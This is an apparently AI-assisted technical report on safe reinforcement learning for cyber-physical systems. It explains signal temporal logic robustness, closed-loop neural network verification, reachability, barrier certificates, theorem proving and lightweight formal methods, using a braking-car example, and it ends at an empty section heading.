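# Safe reinforcement learning with lightweight formal methods for cyber-physical systems

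## Learned controllers for physical systems and how their requirements are written

Safe reinforcement learning studies how to train controllers by trial and error without letting them do harm. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Engineers use it for cars, drones, spacecraft and industrial plants, where a good controller is often hard to write by hand, but the learning procedure gives no assurance that the finished controller is safe. Formal methods offer one remedy. They are the branch of computer science that states requirements in languages with exact meaning and reasons about them mathematically. Full, or heavyweight, verification proves before deployment that every behaviour of the modelled system meets its specification. Lightweight formal methods cover only part of the system, the requirement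 or the analysis, to reduce the work involved.

The learned controllers in this report run cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and acts on a physical process in real time. Examples include cars, drones and insulin pumps. At fixed intervals, the software reads the sensors, computes a command and sends it to the motors, brakes or valves. The physical process continues whether or not the software has finished computing. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes such systems, ranging from a one-dimensional thermostat to a self-driving car.

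### Learning by trial and error

The running example is a car that starts 30 m from a stationary obstacle, moving toward it at 10 m/s. Once a second, its controller chooses an acceleration of +2, 0 or −5 m/s² and holds it until the next choice or until the car comes to rest. The car must always stay at least 2 m from the obstacle.

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write as a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states, and the car's state is its distance and speed. A is the set of actions, here the three accelerations. P gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state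 and action. The toy car has no randomness, but a model of a real car on a wet road would need probabilities. After one second at acceleration a, a toy car at distance d and speed v is at distance d − v − a/2 with speed v + a, unless it stops first.

A policy is the learned rule that maps what the controller observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. In current work it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of discounted rewards. The learner typically has no formula for P, so it has to learn what its actions do by taking them. Sometimes it exploits, choosing the best action it knows, and sometimes it explores, trying other actions to learn from them. Suppose the car receives a positive reward for approaching the obstacle quickly and a negative reward for crashing. An untrained policy will sooner or later accelerate from 10 m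 away, and the learner will lower its estimate of that choice only after the car crashes.

Unlike a crash in a simulator, a crash on a physical machine may destroy the machine or hurt a bystander. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) notes that reinforcement learning gives no safety guarantee during or after learning. Penalties in the reward can discourage unsafe actions, but a trained policy may still pick one even after it has stopped exploring. Safety is especially difficult for robots that work by touch. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) surveys learning for jobs such as grinding, insertion and cutting, where exploration can harm the robot, its surroundings or people nearby. In these jobs, the motion switches abruptly between free movement, impact, sticking and sliding. A command to move a few millimetres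 into a stiff surface produces a large force, so a position that looks harmless can be dangerous.

Where a good simulator exists, there is a strong case for doing all the training in it, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argue that many systems have none. A data centre's cooling plant and the handling of soft objects are both too complex to model properly, so a controller for either can only learn on the real system. Often only one copy of that system exists, which also rules out the usual method of running thousands of environments in parallel.

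Recent work has made training on robots less destructive, but safety concerns remain. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reduces the falls of walking robots during training by letting a recovery controller intervene. Its experiments are all in simulation, and the paper states that its method cannot replace emergency stops, human supervision or formal safety validation. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on real robots and relies on hand-written geometric rules for safety. Such rules suit a workspace whose boundaries an engineer can define in advance, unlike traffic, where the boundaries move.

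### What a physical system demands

Almost any physical system can damage itself or its surroundings, so it has limits on quantities such as temperature, contact force, battery charge, and distance to moving obstacles. These limits apply at every instant, so a car that keeps an average of 15 m from an obstacle has still failed if it touches the obstacle once. Research on reinforcement learning has mostly reported average return, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that this is the wrong summary for a factory, where an algorithm must work on every robot. They also observe that violations are very rare in the logs of a working system, and that operators have often never specified the constraints because everybody took them for granted. Both observations matter for learning the limits from data.

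The controller must also compute each command within the system's control period, which may be milliseconds for a robot and minutes for the heating of a building. Sensors and actuators add their own delays. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention a robot vehicle whose brakes responded late. Its designers had to include recent history in the learner's state so that it could learn the effect of the delay. Control is also sampled, so the controller acts only at intervals. The example car makes one decision per second, so at 12 m/s it travels 12 m between decisions.

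A physical system's states are continuous, so no table can list them all, and sensors measure them imperfectly. For example, wear in a joint or build-up in a pipe may not appear in any reading. The standard model for imperfect sensing is the partially observable MDP, which adds a function O(x | s), the probability of observing x when the true state is s. The policy chooses actions based on x, even though whether a collision occurs depends on s.

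Finally, the limits often apply during training too. A controller learning on a real system trains while it operates, so it has to behave acceptably throughout. Some methods violate constraints while learning but end with a policy that respects them, whereas others aim to learn without any violations. A car learning on a public road would need the second kind. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) attributes the slow uptake of reinforcement learning outside research mainly to the gap between experimental set-ups and the poorly defined realities of working systems.

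### Safety and liveness

If operators haven't stated their constraints, someone has to, and it helps to know the two kinds of requirement that computer scientists distinguish. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as the set of executions that satisfy it. P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has a finite beginning σᵢ, consisting of its first i states, such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β. The bad thing thus happens at an identifiable point and cannot be repaired later. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has at least one continuation β with αβ ∈ P, so it is never too late for the good thing to happen.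 Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "The robot waits until the door opens" requires that the robot not move before the door opens (safety) and that the door eventually open (liveness).

"Keep at least 2 m away" is a safety property, since a car that has come within 1.9 m has failed whatever it does next. "The car eventually stops" is a liveness property, because however long a car has been moving, it could still stop later. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, because a car that must stop within 5 s and is still rolling after that has already failed. Könighofer and colleagues also classify "The UAV must reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety property.

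This matters because a program that checks a finite recording can detect violations of a safety property but never of a liveness property. Physical tasks nearly always have deadlines, so much of what engineers want from them can be checked while the system runs. "Safety" here describes a logical form and need not involve injury. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is that requests are served in the order they arrive.

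### Two languages for requirements

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for specifying programs, is the usual starting point. Its basic elements are atomic propositions, yes-or-no facts about a state such as "the car is at rest". Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give its grammar as

φ ::= true | false | p | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | φ₁ ⇒ φ₂ | ○φ | ◇φ | □φ | φ₁ U φ₂

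where p is an atomic proposition and the vertical bars separate the forms that a formula φ may take. The first few connectives are the ordinary "not", "and", "or" and "implies". The other four concern time:

- ○φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- ◇φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- □φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ₁ U φ₂ ("until"): φ₂ holds at some point, and φ₁ holds at every step before it.

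The operators can be nested. If O₁ means "the robot is in the first office", then □◇O₁ requires that at every moment the robot will visit that office again, so it must keep returning forever. Without the ◇, □O₁ would require the robot to be in the office at all times.

LTL grew up around digital programs, and Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, identify three features that fit physical systems badly. Time is a succession of steps without durations, the states are discrete, and the answer is a bare yes or no. Later logics, among them metric temporal logic, dealt with the first by attaching time intervals to the operators. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, then introduced what is now called signal temporal logic (STL), which keeps the intervals and replaces the atomic propositions with inequalities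 over real-valued signals. Manganaris and colleagues write its grammar as

ψ ::= μ(s) ≥ c | ¬ψ | ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ | ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂ | ψ₁ ⇒ ψ₂ | ◇[a,b] ψ | □[a,b] ψ | ψ₁ U[a,b] ψ₂

Here μ is a real-valued function of the state, c is a threshold, and the interval from a to b is measured from the moment of evaluation. The "next" operator no longer appears because continuous time has no next moment.

The car's requirement to keep its distance is □[0,5] (d ≥ 2), and its requirement to come to a halt is ◇[0,5] (v ≤ 0.1), with time in seconds. A speed of at most 0.1 m/s counts as "at rest" because a real speed sensor seldom reads exactly zero.

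### Robustness, computed on one trace

Donzé and Maler's third complaint, about the yes-or-no answer, remains. For a requirement x ≤ c, a value slightly above c and a value far above c both count as violations, although the first might be due to sensor noise. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) illustrates the same problem with two signals that both satisfy "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time units". A little bounded noise makes one of them violate the requirement. The paper's robustness degree is, informally, the largest disturbance to a signal that leaves the verdict unchanged.

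In practice people compute an estimate of it by working through the formula piece by piece, and Donzé and Maler give the rules for STL:

- An inequality f(x) ≥ 0 has the value f(x) at that moment.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the minimum of its two parts, and "or" takes the maximum.
- "Always" takes the minimum over its time interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum.
- For "until", take each time t′ in the interval, find the smaller of φ₂'s value at t′ and φ₁'s lowest value before t′, and keep the largest result.

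The value of a conjunction is the lower of its two parts' values, and the value of an "always" formula is the lowest value over its time interval. A positive value means that the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it violates it. Reinforcement learning research still uses this definition, for example in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026).

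Suppose the car's controller accelerates for one second and then brakes until the car is at rest.

| Time (s) | Distance d (m) | Speed v (m/s) | d − 2 | 0.1 − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 28 | −9.9 |
| 1 | 19 | 12 | 17 | −11.9 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 7 | 7.5 | −6.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | −1.9 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.1 |

In the last interval the car needs only 0.4 s and 0.4 m to stop and then stands still, so the fifth second would add nothing. "Always distance at least 2" scores 2.6, the lowest entry in the fourth column. "Within 5 s, speed at most 0.1" scores 0.1, the highest entry in the fifth column. Their conjunction takes the smaller score, 0.1. If the car had coasted at 10 m/s instead, it would have hit the obstacle after three seconds, where d − 2 would be −2, so the distance requirement would have scored −2.

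Donzé and Maler restate a theorem of Fainekos and Pappas: if a formula has robustness r on a signal, the verdict is the same for any other signal that keeps the values of the formula's inequalities within r of the original values at every moment. The verdict on distance would therefore not change with any error of less than 2.6 m in the recorded distances, but an error of just over 0.1 m/s in the final speed could change the verdict on stopping. The theorem covers only errors in the recording. If the car's distance sensor had been wrong by 2 m during the drive, the car might have braked at a different time and produced a different trace.

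The recording also has gaps, because the table shows the car at five moments and the requirement covers the time between them too. Fainekos and Pappas derive conditions under which samples are enough to decide whether the continuous signal meets a requirement. The main condition is that the signal must not change more between two samples than the robustness value allows. The example car fails this condition, covering 11 m in the first second against a margin of 2.6 m. The verdict on distance is still correct because the obstacle doesn't move and the car never reverses, so the distance only shrinks and is smallest at the last sample. If the obstacle were a pedestrian who stepped forward and back within a second, the table could miss the dangerous moment.

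Robustness in this sense also doesn't measure timing. If the car had stopped exactly at the 5 s deadline, the stopping requirement would still have scored 0.1, even though any further delay would have violated it. Donzé and Maler propose a second measure, time robustness, which records how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. On the sampled trace, the car stops at 4 s, so it could stop up to one second later and still meet the requirement.

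A more basic defect is that the conjunction takes the minimum of 2.6 metres and 0.1 metres per second, which are in different units and cannot be meaningfully compared. Measuring speed in millimetres per second would change the stopping requirement's value from 0.1 to 100 and the conjunction's from 0.1 to 2.6, for the same drive. Such changes can affect the size of the result but not its sign. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in a richer logic, where it comes directly from the standard rules for STL, and notes that the resulting value has no direct physical interpretation. The usual fix is to divide each signal and threshold by its known operating range, which makes the values dimensionless.

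*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls this normalization essential in practice and gives an example. A robot's position, which ranges from 0 to 10, must exceed 5, and its battery level, which ranges from 0 to 100, must exceed 30. Without normalization, the conjunction scores 1 at position 6 whether the battery is at 31 or 100.

Even with normalization, the score of a conjunction can fail to distinguish between controllers. In the car example, speed cannot fall below zero, so the stopping requirement can never score more than 0.1 m/s, and this ceiling sets the score of the whole conjunction in most successful runs. A controller that brakes at once stops 20 m from the obstacle and scores 18 for distance, but its conjunction scores 0.1, the same as that of the controller that accelerated first and stopped at 4.6 m. Dividing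 by the operating ranges would shrink both conjunction scores by the same factor, so they would still be tied.

These calculations score one run at a time. Donzé and Maler call this lightweight verification, in contrast to checking every behaviour of a system. In the car example, the controller chooses one of three actions each second for five seconds. That makes 243 possible action sequences from the one starting state, and a computer can score them all almost instantly. But if the car may start at any distance between 20 and 40 m and at any speed up to 15 m/s, there are infinitely many possible runs, so scoring them one by one cannot cover them all.

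## Proving a controller safe before it runs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) defines verification as either guaranteeing a property for an infinite set of inputs or finding a counterexample that violates it. The example car's range of starting distances and speeds contains such a counterexample. At 15 m/s the car needs 22.5 m to stop, so no controller can stop it in time if it starts 20 m away. Engineers would learn this before building the car.

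People who favour full verification usually start from the limits of testing. If failures occur at random, an engineer who wants 95% confidence that a car fails less than once per million hours needs about three million hours of driving without a failure. Any change to the controller restarts the count. The test conditions also have to resemble those the car will meet later, and testing on public roads exposes other people to the risk. A proof avoids all of these problems if its model of the car and the road is right.

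Testing can also miss a dangerous case that lies close to a safe one. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that advises a pilot on how to avoid another aircraft about 130 feet below. The pilot may comply with more or less acceleration, and the two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. When the pilot's aircraft is initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, verification tools prove the advice safe for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration. If the pilot instead always picks the permitted acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together, the same tools find a violation, which tests with typical pilots could easily have missed.

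Such a proof has to cover both the network and its surroundings, because each command changes what the sensors read next. "Never collide", for example, is a property of the network and the car together. Verifiers can show that every input to a network from a set X gives an output in a set Y, even for quite large networks, but this alone can't establish that a controller is safe. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* calls this open-loop verification, and calls verification that includes the surroundings closed-loop. There are four main ways to do closed-loop verification.

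### Pushing sets of states through the loop

Set propagation simulates all the runs together, using a set of states in place of a single state:

1. Start with the set of all possible initial states.
2. Compute a range that contains every command the network could give for those states.
3. Apply the physics for one control period to get a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check whether this set overlaps the unsafe states, and repeat until the end of the chosen period.

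The simplest version of step 2 uses intervals. For each neuron, the tool multiplies each input's range by its weight, then adds the smallest products to get a lower bound and the largest products to get an upper bound. It then applies the activation function to both bounds. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If a neuron computes ReLU(2x + 8y) and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its output lies between 0 and 10.

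The computed sets include every state the system can reach and may include others. If they contain no unsafe states, no real run can reach one. If they do contain unsafe states, the controller may be unsafe or the sets may be too large, so the tool has to return "unknown".

Suppose a tiny network now controls the example car and brakes with acceleration a = −0.5 × ReLU(v), where v is the car's speed. The car starts exactly 30 m away at between 8 and 10 m/s. Its speed halves every second, and it never comes closer than 15 m. Interval arithmetic gives a very different result.

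| Time (s) | Actual speeds (m/s) | Computed speeds (m/s) | Actual closest distance (m) | Computed closest distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 4 to 5 | 3 to 6 | 22.5 | 22 |
| 2 | 2 to 2.5 | 0 to 4.5 | 18.8 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 1 to 1.25 | −2.25 to 4.5 | 16.9 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 to 0.63 | −4.5 to 4.5 | 15.9 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 0.25 to 0.31 | −6.75 to 4.5 | 15.5 | 3.3 |
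| 6 | 0.13 to 0.16 | −9 to 4.5 | 15.2 | −1.3 |

The computed range of speeds is already too wide after the first second. The network's commands range from −5 to −4 m/s², and the lowest computed speed, 3 m/s, comes from combining the slowest car (8 m/s) with the hardest braking (5 m/s²). No real run contains that combination, because the network brakes that hard only at 10 m/s. The next step starts from this range and widens it further. The method can therefore prove that the car keeps its 2 m for five seconds but not for the sixth, although the car has nearly stopped by then.

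Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces helps. If the tool analyzes starting speeds of 8 to 9 and 9 to 10 m/s separately, the proof holds for seven seconds instead of five. But the number of pieces grows quickly when there are several state variables.

A better remedy is to track how quantities depend on each other. The speed is 9 + ε, where ε is an unknown between −1 and 1. The command is then −4.5 − 0.5ε, and the next speed is their sum, 4.5 + 0.5ε, which gives the exact range, 4 to 5 m/s. Sets in this form are called zonotopes, and Landers and Doryab note that such relational methods often give much tighter bounds than intervals. But zonotopes are exact only while everything is linear. When a neuron's input range includes zero, or the physics involves curves such as sines, the tool must approximate, and the errors again build up from step to step.

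Exact methods for verifying the network itself treat each ReLU neuron as two linear cases, one for positive and one for negative input, and use a solver to check the combinations. The number of combinations can double with every neuron, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. The collision-avoidance example uses networks with 100 hidden neurons each, which gives up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations per network, or about 10³⁰. Solvers can rule out most of them without checking each one, but a controller also calls its network again at every time step.

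### The largest systems that the tools can handle

The best measure of progress is an annual friendly competition for closed-loop systems with neural network controllers. It began in 2019 with three tools, Verisig, Sherlock and an early version of NNV. The 2026 edition, which Sasaki and colleagues report, had four different ones: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. They attempted 12 benchmark problems on the same hardware, and some of the results were:

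| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | All four tools verified it, each in under 4 s |
| Quadrotor reaching and holding an altitude | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | CORA verified it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min; JuliaReach could not |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Two tools verified the ordinary controller; all four verified one trained for robustness |
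| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | No tool verified it |

The quadrotor is the largest physical system on the list. CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach found a proof only after its developers shrank the starting range from ±0.4 to ±0.004 in each of six variables. The 2025 competition used the same 12 problems, and the returning tools verified essentially the same ones in both years. The main change in 2026 was speed. JuliaReach cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

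None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and no benchmark has more than 12 inputs. Networks of this size are enough for many control tasks in which the inputs are a few measured quantities, but they are far too small for a policy that takes in camera images.

A system with few state variables can still be hard to verify. The docking spacecraft has only four and simple dynamics, but its permitted speed depends nonlinearly on its distance from the target. CORA's computed sets grew uncontrollably over the 40 seconds, although simulated runs looked stable. Frequent control updates also make verification harder. A pole balanced on a cart needs a new command every 0.02 s, so a ten-second proof passes through the network 500 times, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. CORA verified the cart only after its developers reduced each starting range to 40% of its original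 width.

The navigation robot's developers trained one controller with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with a method that updates the network on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 s to verify the first controller and 2.3 s to verify the second. Engineers can therefore make verification much faster by choosing a training method with verification in mind.

Whether a controller is proved safe can depend on how its timing is modeled. For the single pendulum, three tools modeled the controller as the benchmark specifies, updating its command every 0.05 s and holding it in between, and proved that the pendulum meets its requirement. The tool immrax supports only controllers that respond continuously, and under that assumption it found a violation with the same network.

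### A game against the disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backward from the unsafe states to find every state from which some controller could keep the system safe whatever the surroundings do. It treats control as a game in which the controller tries to keep the safety margin high, while a disturbance, such as wind or a slippery road, pushes the margin as low as possible.

Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, which for the car is d − 2. Let f(x, a, w) be the next state after action a and disturbance w. The calculation in discrete time is

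V₀(x) = l(x)

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min( l(x), maxₐ min_w Vₖ(f(x, a, w)) )

Vₖ(x) is the lowest margin over the next k steps when the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as harmful as possible. If it is negative, no controller can guarantee safety from x. As the time steps shrink, the recursion becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation.

Suppose the car's brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s², depending on the road. The controller's safest choice is to brake fully, which on the worst road stops the car in v²/8 metres. Over a long enough period, the value becomes d − 2 − v²/8. At 10 m/s and a distance of 30 m, the value is 15.5 m. The safe region at that speed starts at 14.5 m, so a car 14 m away is not guaranteed to keep the 2 m gap.

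The car is simple enough for a formula. For most systems a computer has to store V at the points of a grid and update every point at every step. With 100 points along each axis, the grid grows as follows, at 8 bytes per value:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 80 kilobytes |
| 4 | 100 million | 800 megabytes |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 8 terabytes |

The quadrotor's 12 variables would need 10²⁴ points. A faster computer barely helps, because each extra variable multiplies the work by 100.

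The same recursion can check a particular learned controller if the network's action replaces the maximum over a. The network's size then matters much less than in set propagation, because the computer only evaluates the network at the grid points. But the values between grid points are interpolated estimates, so the result is a proof only if someone also bounds the interpolation error.

### Certificates that replace a long simulation with one step

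A certificate is a function whose properties imply that a system is safe or stable. For safety, the usual choice is a barrier certificate. If x⁺ is the state that follows x under the controller, a function B is a barrier certificate when

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every possible starting state,
- B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state, and
- whenever B(x) ≥ 0, B(x⁺) ≥ 0 as well.

The system starts where B is at least zero, and no step can take it below zero, so it never reaches an unsafe state. If there are disturbances, the third condition must hold for all of them. Engineers check a certificate before deployment, but they also use barrier functions as filters that correct commands while a system runs.

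For the car that brakes at half its speed, B = d − 1.5v − 2 works. One step changes the distance to d − 0.75v and the speed to 0.5v, so the new value of B is d − 0.75v − 0.75v − 2, which is the same as the old one. At the start, B is at least 30 − 15 − 2 = 13. B is negative whenever a car moving forward or standing still is less than 2 m from the obstacle. This proves the car safe for all time, whereas interval arithmetic failed after five seconds.

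Engineers can prove that a system settles at a target state by finding a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. The decrease must also not fade away before the system reaches the target, and shrinking by a fixed fraction at each step is enough to ensure this. For the car's speed, v² works because each step divides it by four. The speed therefore tends to zero, but a car that starts at 10 m/s takes seven seconds to get below 0.1 m/s. This controller keeps its distance but violates the requirement to stop within five seconds, so engineers need to prove each requirement separately.

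Finding the function is the hard part, because no general method produces one. A failed search doesn't show that the system is unsafe. For complicated systems, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate, penalizing it at every sampled state where one of the conditions fails. Manganaris and colleagues include learned certificates in their survey of formal methods for robots.

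Even if the penalty falls to zero, the conditions may fail between the samples. Suppose that B(x⁺) is at least 0.02 at samples 0.1 m apart, and that it can change by as much as 1 per metre. Halfway between two samples, it could be 0.05 lower and therefore negative. A run that passes through that gap could leave the safe region, and the argument by induction would no longer hold. So a separate program has to check the conditions over the whole region, using either bounds like those in set propagation or an exact solver. If it finds a counterexample, the developers add that state to the training data and try again. This check covers only one time step, so errors don't accumulate, but it has to handle the controller and the certificate network together.

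### Theorem proving for unlimited time

Set propagation covers a fixed period. Mitsch argues that over-approximation limits its guarantees in practice to seconds, which is too short to support conclusions about a flight of several hours. The competition's results are consistent with this, as its longest successful proof covers 20 seconds. Mitsch also objects that these tools contain a lot of code in which a mistake could make a proof wrong.

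The alternative is to use a theorem prover such as KeYmaera X, which works on hybrid systems, those that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. In Mitsch's model, the controller picks a command, an adversary picks a disturbance, and a differential equation describes the motion for at most T seconds. This cycle repeats any number of times. To prove safety, the user supplies an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and after every cycle, much like the condition B ≥ 0.

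Putting the network's formula directly into such a model usually makes it infeasible to prove safety for unlimited time. Mitsch therefore replaces the network in the model with a control envelope, a list of rules about which commands are acceptable in which situations. The theorem prover shows that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe, and a neural network verifier shows that the network stays within it for every input.

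For the example car with its original three choices and reliable brakes, the invariant is d ≥ 2 + v²/10, which means the car can still stop in time. The envelope permits an action only if the invariant will still hold one second later. At 10 m/s, the car may accelerate if it is at least 27.4 m from the obstacle and coast if it is at least 22 m away. Otherwise it must brake. The remaining step is to prove that the network never chooses to accelerate or coast when the envelope forbids it. This proof doesn't involve repeated steps, so it can use open-loop tools. Most of these tools accept only linear constraints, but the car's envelope contains v². Mitsch describes work with Teuber and Platzer that extends the tools to nonlinear constraints.

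Splitting the problem this way avoids compounding errors, but someone has to find the invariant and the envelope, and the proof may need expert guidance. Mitsch sketches the full framework and lists extracting an envelope from a trained network as an open problem. Fulton and Platzer had earlier used a proved model to restrict a controller's actions while it learns.

### What AI-written proofs make cheaper

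The main objection to theorem proving has long been the amount of expert labour it requires. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler whose verification took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq. AI has now changed this for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

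Language models' mistakes matter less when they write proofs than in most of their other uses. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model then has to try again. People can therefore trust the result without reading the proof, though they do have to read the statement it proves.

The work also uncovered bugs that years of testing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* mentions one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Advocates of full verification promise that it will find such bugs, and here it did so at a scale that human experts could not have managed.

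Theorem's *lf-lean* also reports a large saving in human work. Translating 1,276 formal statements from Rocq into another proof language, Lean, and proving the translations correct took about two person-days, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of AI agents completed a computer-checked proof of that theorem in a little under two weeks, using about six billion output tokens.

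For cyber-physical systems, the most direct gain is in the surrounding software that reads sensors, schedules commands and switches from the learned controller to a backup. Proofs in hybrid-systems theorem provers should also become easier to produce, since they need the same kind of labour, and an AI system could propose invariants or barrier certificates for a checker to test. The 123 libraries are only indirect evidence for this, because they contain no physical process. Easier proof-writing does little for the other methods. Set propagation is already largely automatic and its difficulty is loose bounds, while a Hamilton-Jacobi grid for six variables still has a trillion points to compute.

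Deciding what to prove also still takes work. In the library project, existing tests settled much of this. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 MB, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. "The program does not crash" is a useful requirement for almost any library, but no comparable ready-made requirement exists for what a car should do at a junction. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions.

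Even for software, a proof covers only what its model includes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that supports a verified version of the zlib compression library. The proof about zlib didn't cover the runtime.

The gap is wider for a physical system. Manufacturers build processors to match a published instruction set, but nobody builds a road to match a braking model. Suppose an AI system proves that the car's code correctly implements the envelope, assuming the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the code may wait until the car is 12 m from the obstacle before it brakes. If ice cuts the braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 16.7 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 5.3 m/s. The proof is still valid because the braking figure was one of its assumptions, so someone has to measure the braking on ice to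 find out that the figure is wrong.

Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, called it unrealistic to expect that all parts of an autonomous cyber-physical system would ever be verified. They doubted that people would write down every specification, and they expected the computation to grow exponentially with the system's size. AI-written proofs have made computation less of an obstacle for conventional code, where a proof can follow the loops and functions. A trained network offers little such structure, and the doubt about specifications is as strong as it was. Xiang and colleagues concluded that checking systems while they run was among the most promising ways forward. Mitsch's framework includes such checks alongside its proofs. A tool called ModelPlex turns the formal model into a monitor that compares the real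 system's behaviour with the proof's assumptions, and a fallback controller can take over when the behaviour violates them.

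## Lightweight formal methods: partial specifications, runtime monitors and falsification

Runtime checks belong to a wider group of techniques that give up completeness to save effort. Jackson and Wing (1996), in *Lightweight formal methods*, argued that attempts to formalize whole systems in very expressive languages had diluted the benefits of formalization. They said a proof usually costs about ten times as much as the specification behind it, and many projects cannot afford even the specification. They thought most developers should try to catch serious errors early, while they are still cheap to fix, and leave full verification to safety-critical work.

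Full verification often cannot handle a learned controller at all, which is a better reason than cost to use lightweight methods for cars, drones and insulin pumps. The networks in the verification competition have at most a thousand neurons, whereas a monitor works the same way for a network of any size. The argument about cost doesn't by itself justify lightweight methods for these systems because they are safety-critical, and AI-written proofs have also weakened it for ordinary software.

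### Four kinds of partiality

Jackson and Wing describe four ways in which a method can be partial:

- Partiality in language means using a specification language that programs can analyse automatically, even if it cannot express everything. STL with bounded time intervals is an example, because a program can always evaluate such a formula on a long enough recording.
- Partiality in modelling means formalizing only the details that are worth the cost. Before they start, engineers should know which risks the specification addresses. For the example car, they might model distance and speed and ignore tyre temperature.
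- Partiality in analysis means giving up the ability to find proofs in order to detect errors reliably.
- Partiality in composition means describing a large system with several partial specifications and no complete account of how they fit together. One team may require the car to keep its distance and another may limit how hard it brakes for the passengers' comfort. Both requirements are reasonable, but in an emergency the car may be unable to meet both.

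The term has become looser since then. *Towards Classification of Lightweight Formal Methods* (Zamansky, Spichkova and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 14 papers with the phrase in their titles and found no agreed meaning. About half used Alloy, Jackson's specification language (seven according to the review's text, eight according to its table). Several of these gave no reason for the word "lightweight" except that they used Alloy. Other papers used it for a notation that needs little mathematics, or for writing a precise specification without proving anything. None of the 14 dealt with partiality in composition.

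Zamansky and colleagues regard cost-effectiveness as the real aim of lightweight formal methods, and partiality as a result of pursuing it. They suggest that a project ask when in development to apply a formal method, to what parts of the system, how rigorously, with which tools, and who will do the work. For the car, the engineers who built the simulator might check the distance limit after training and again on the road, using the simulator and an STL monitor. The questions help to compare options but don't measure anything, and Zamansky and colleagues acknowledge that the costs and gains of formal methods are very hard to estimate.

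### How lightweight methods differ from full verification

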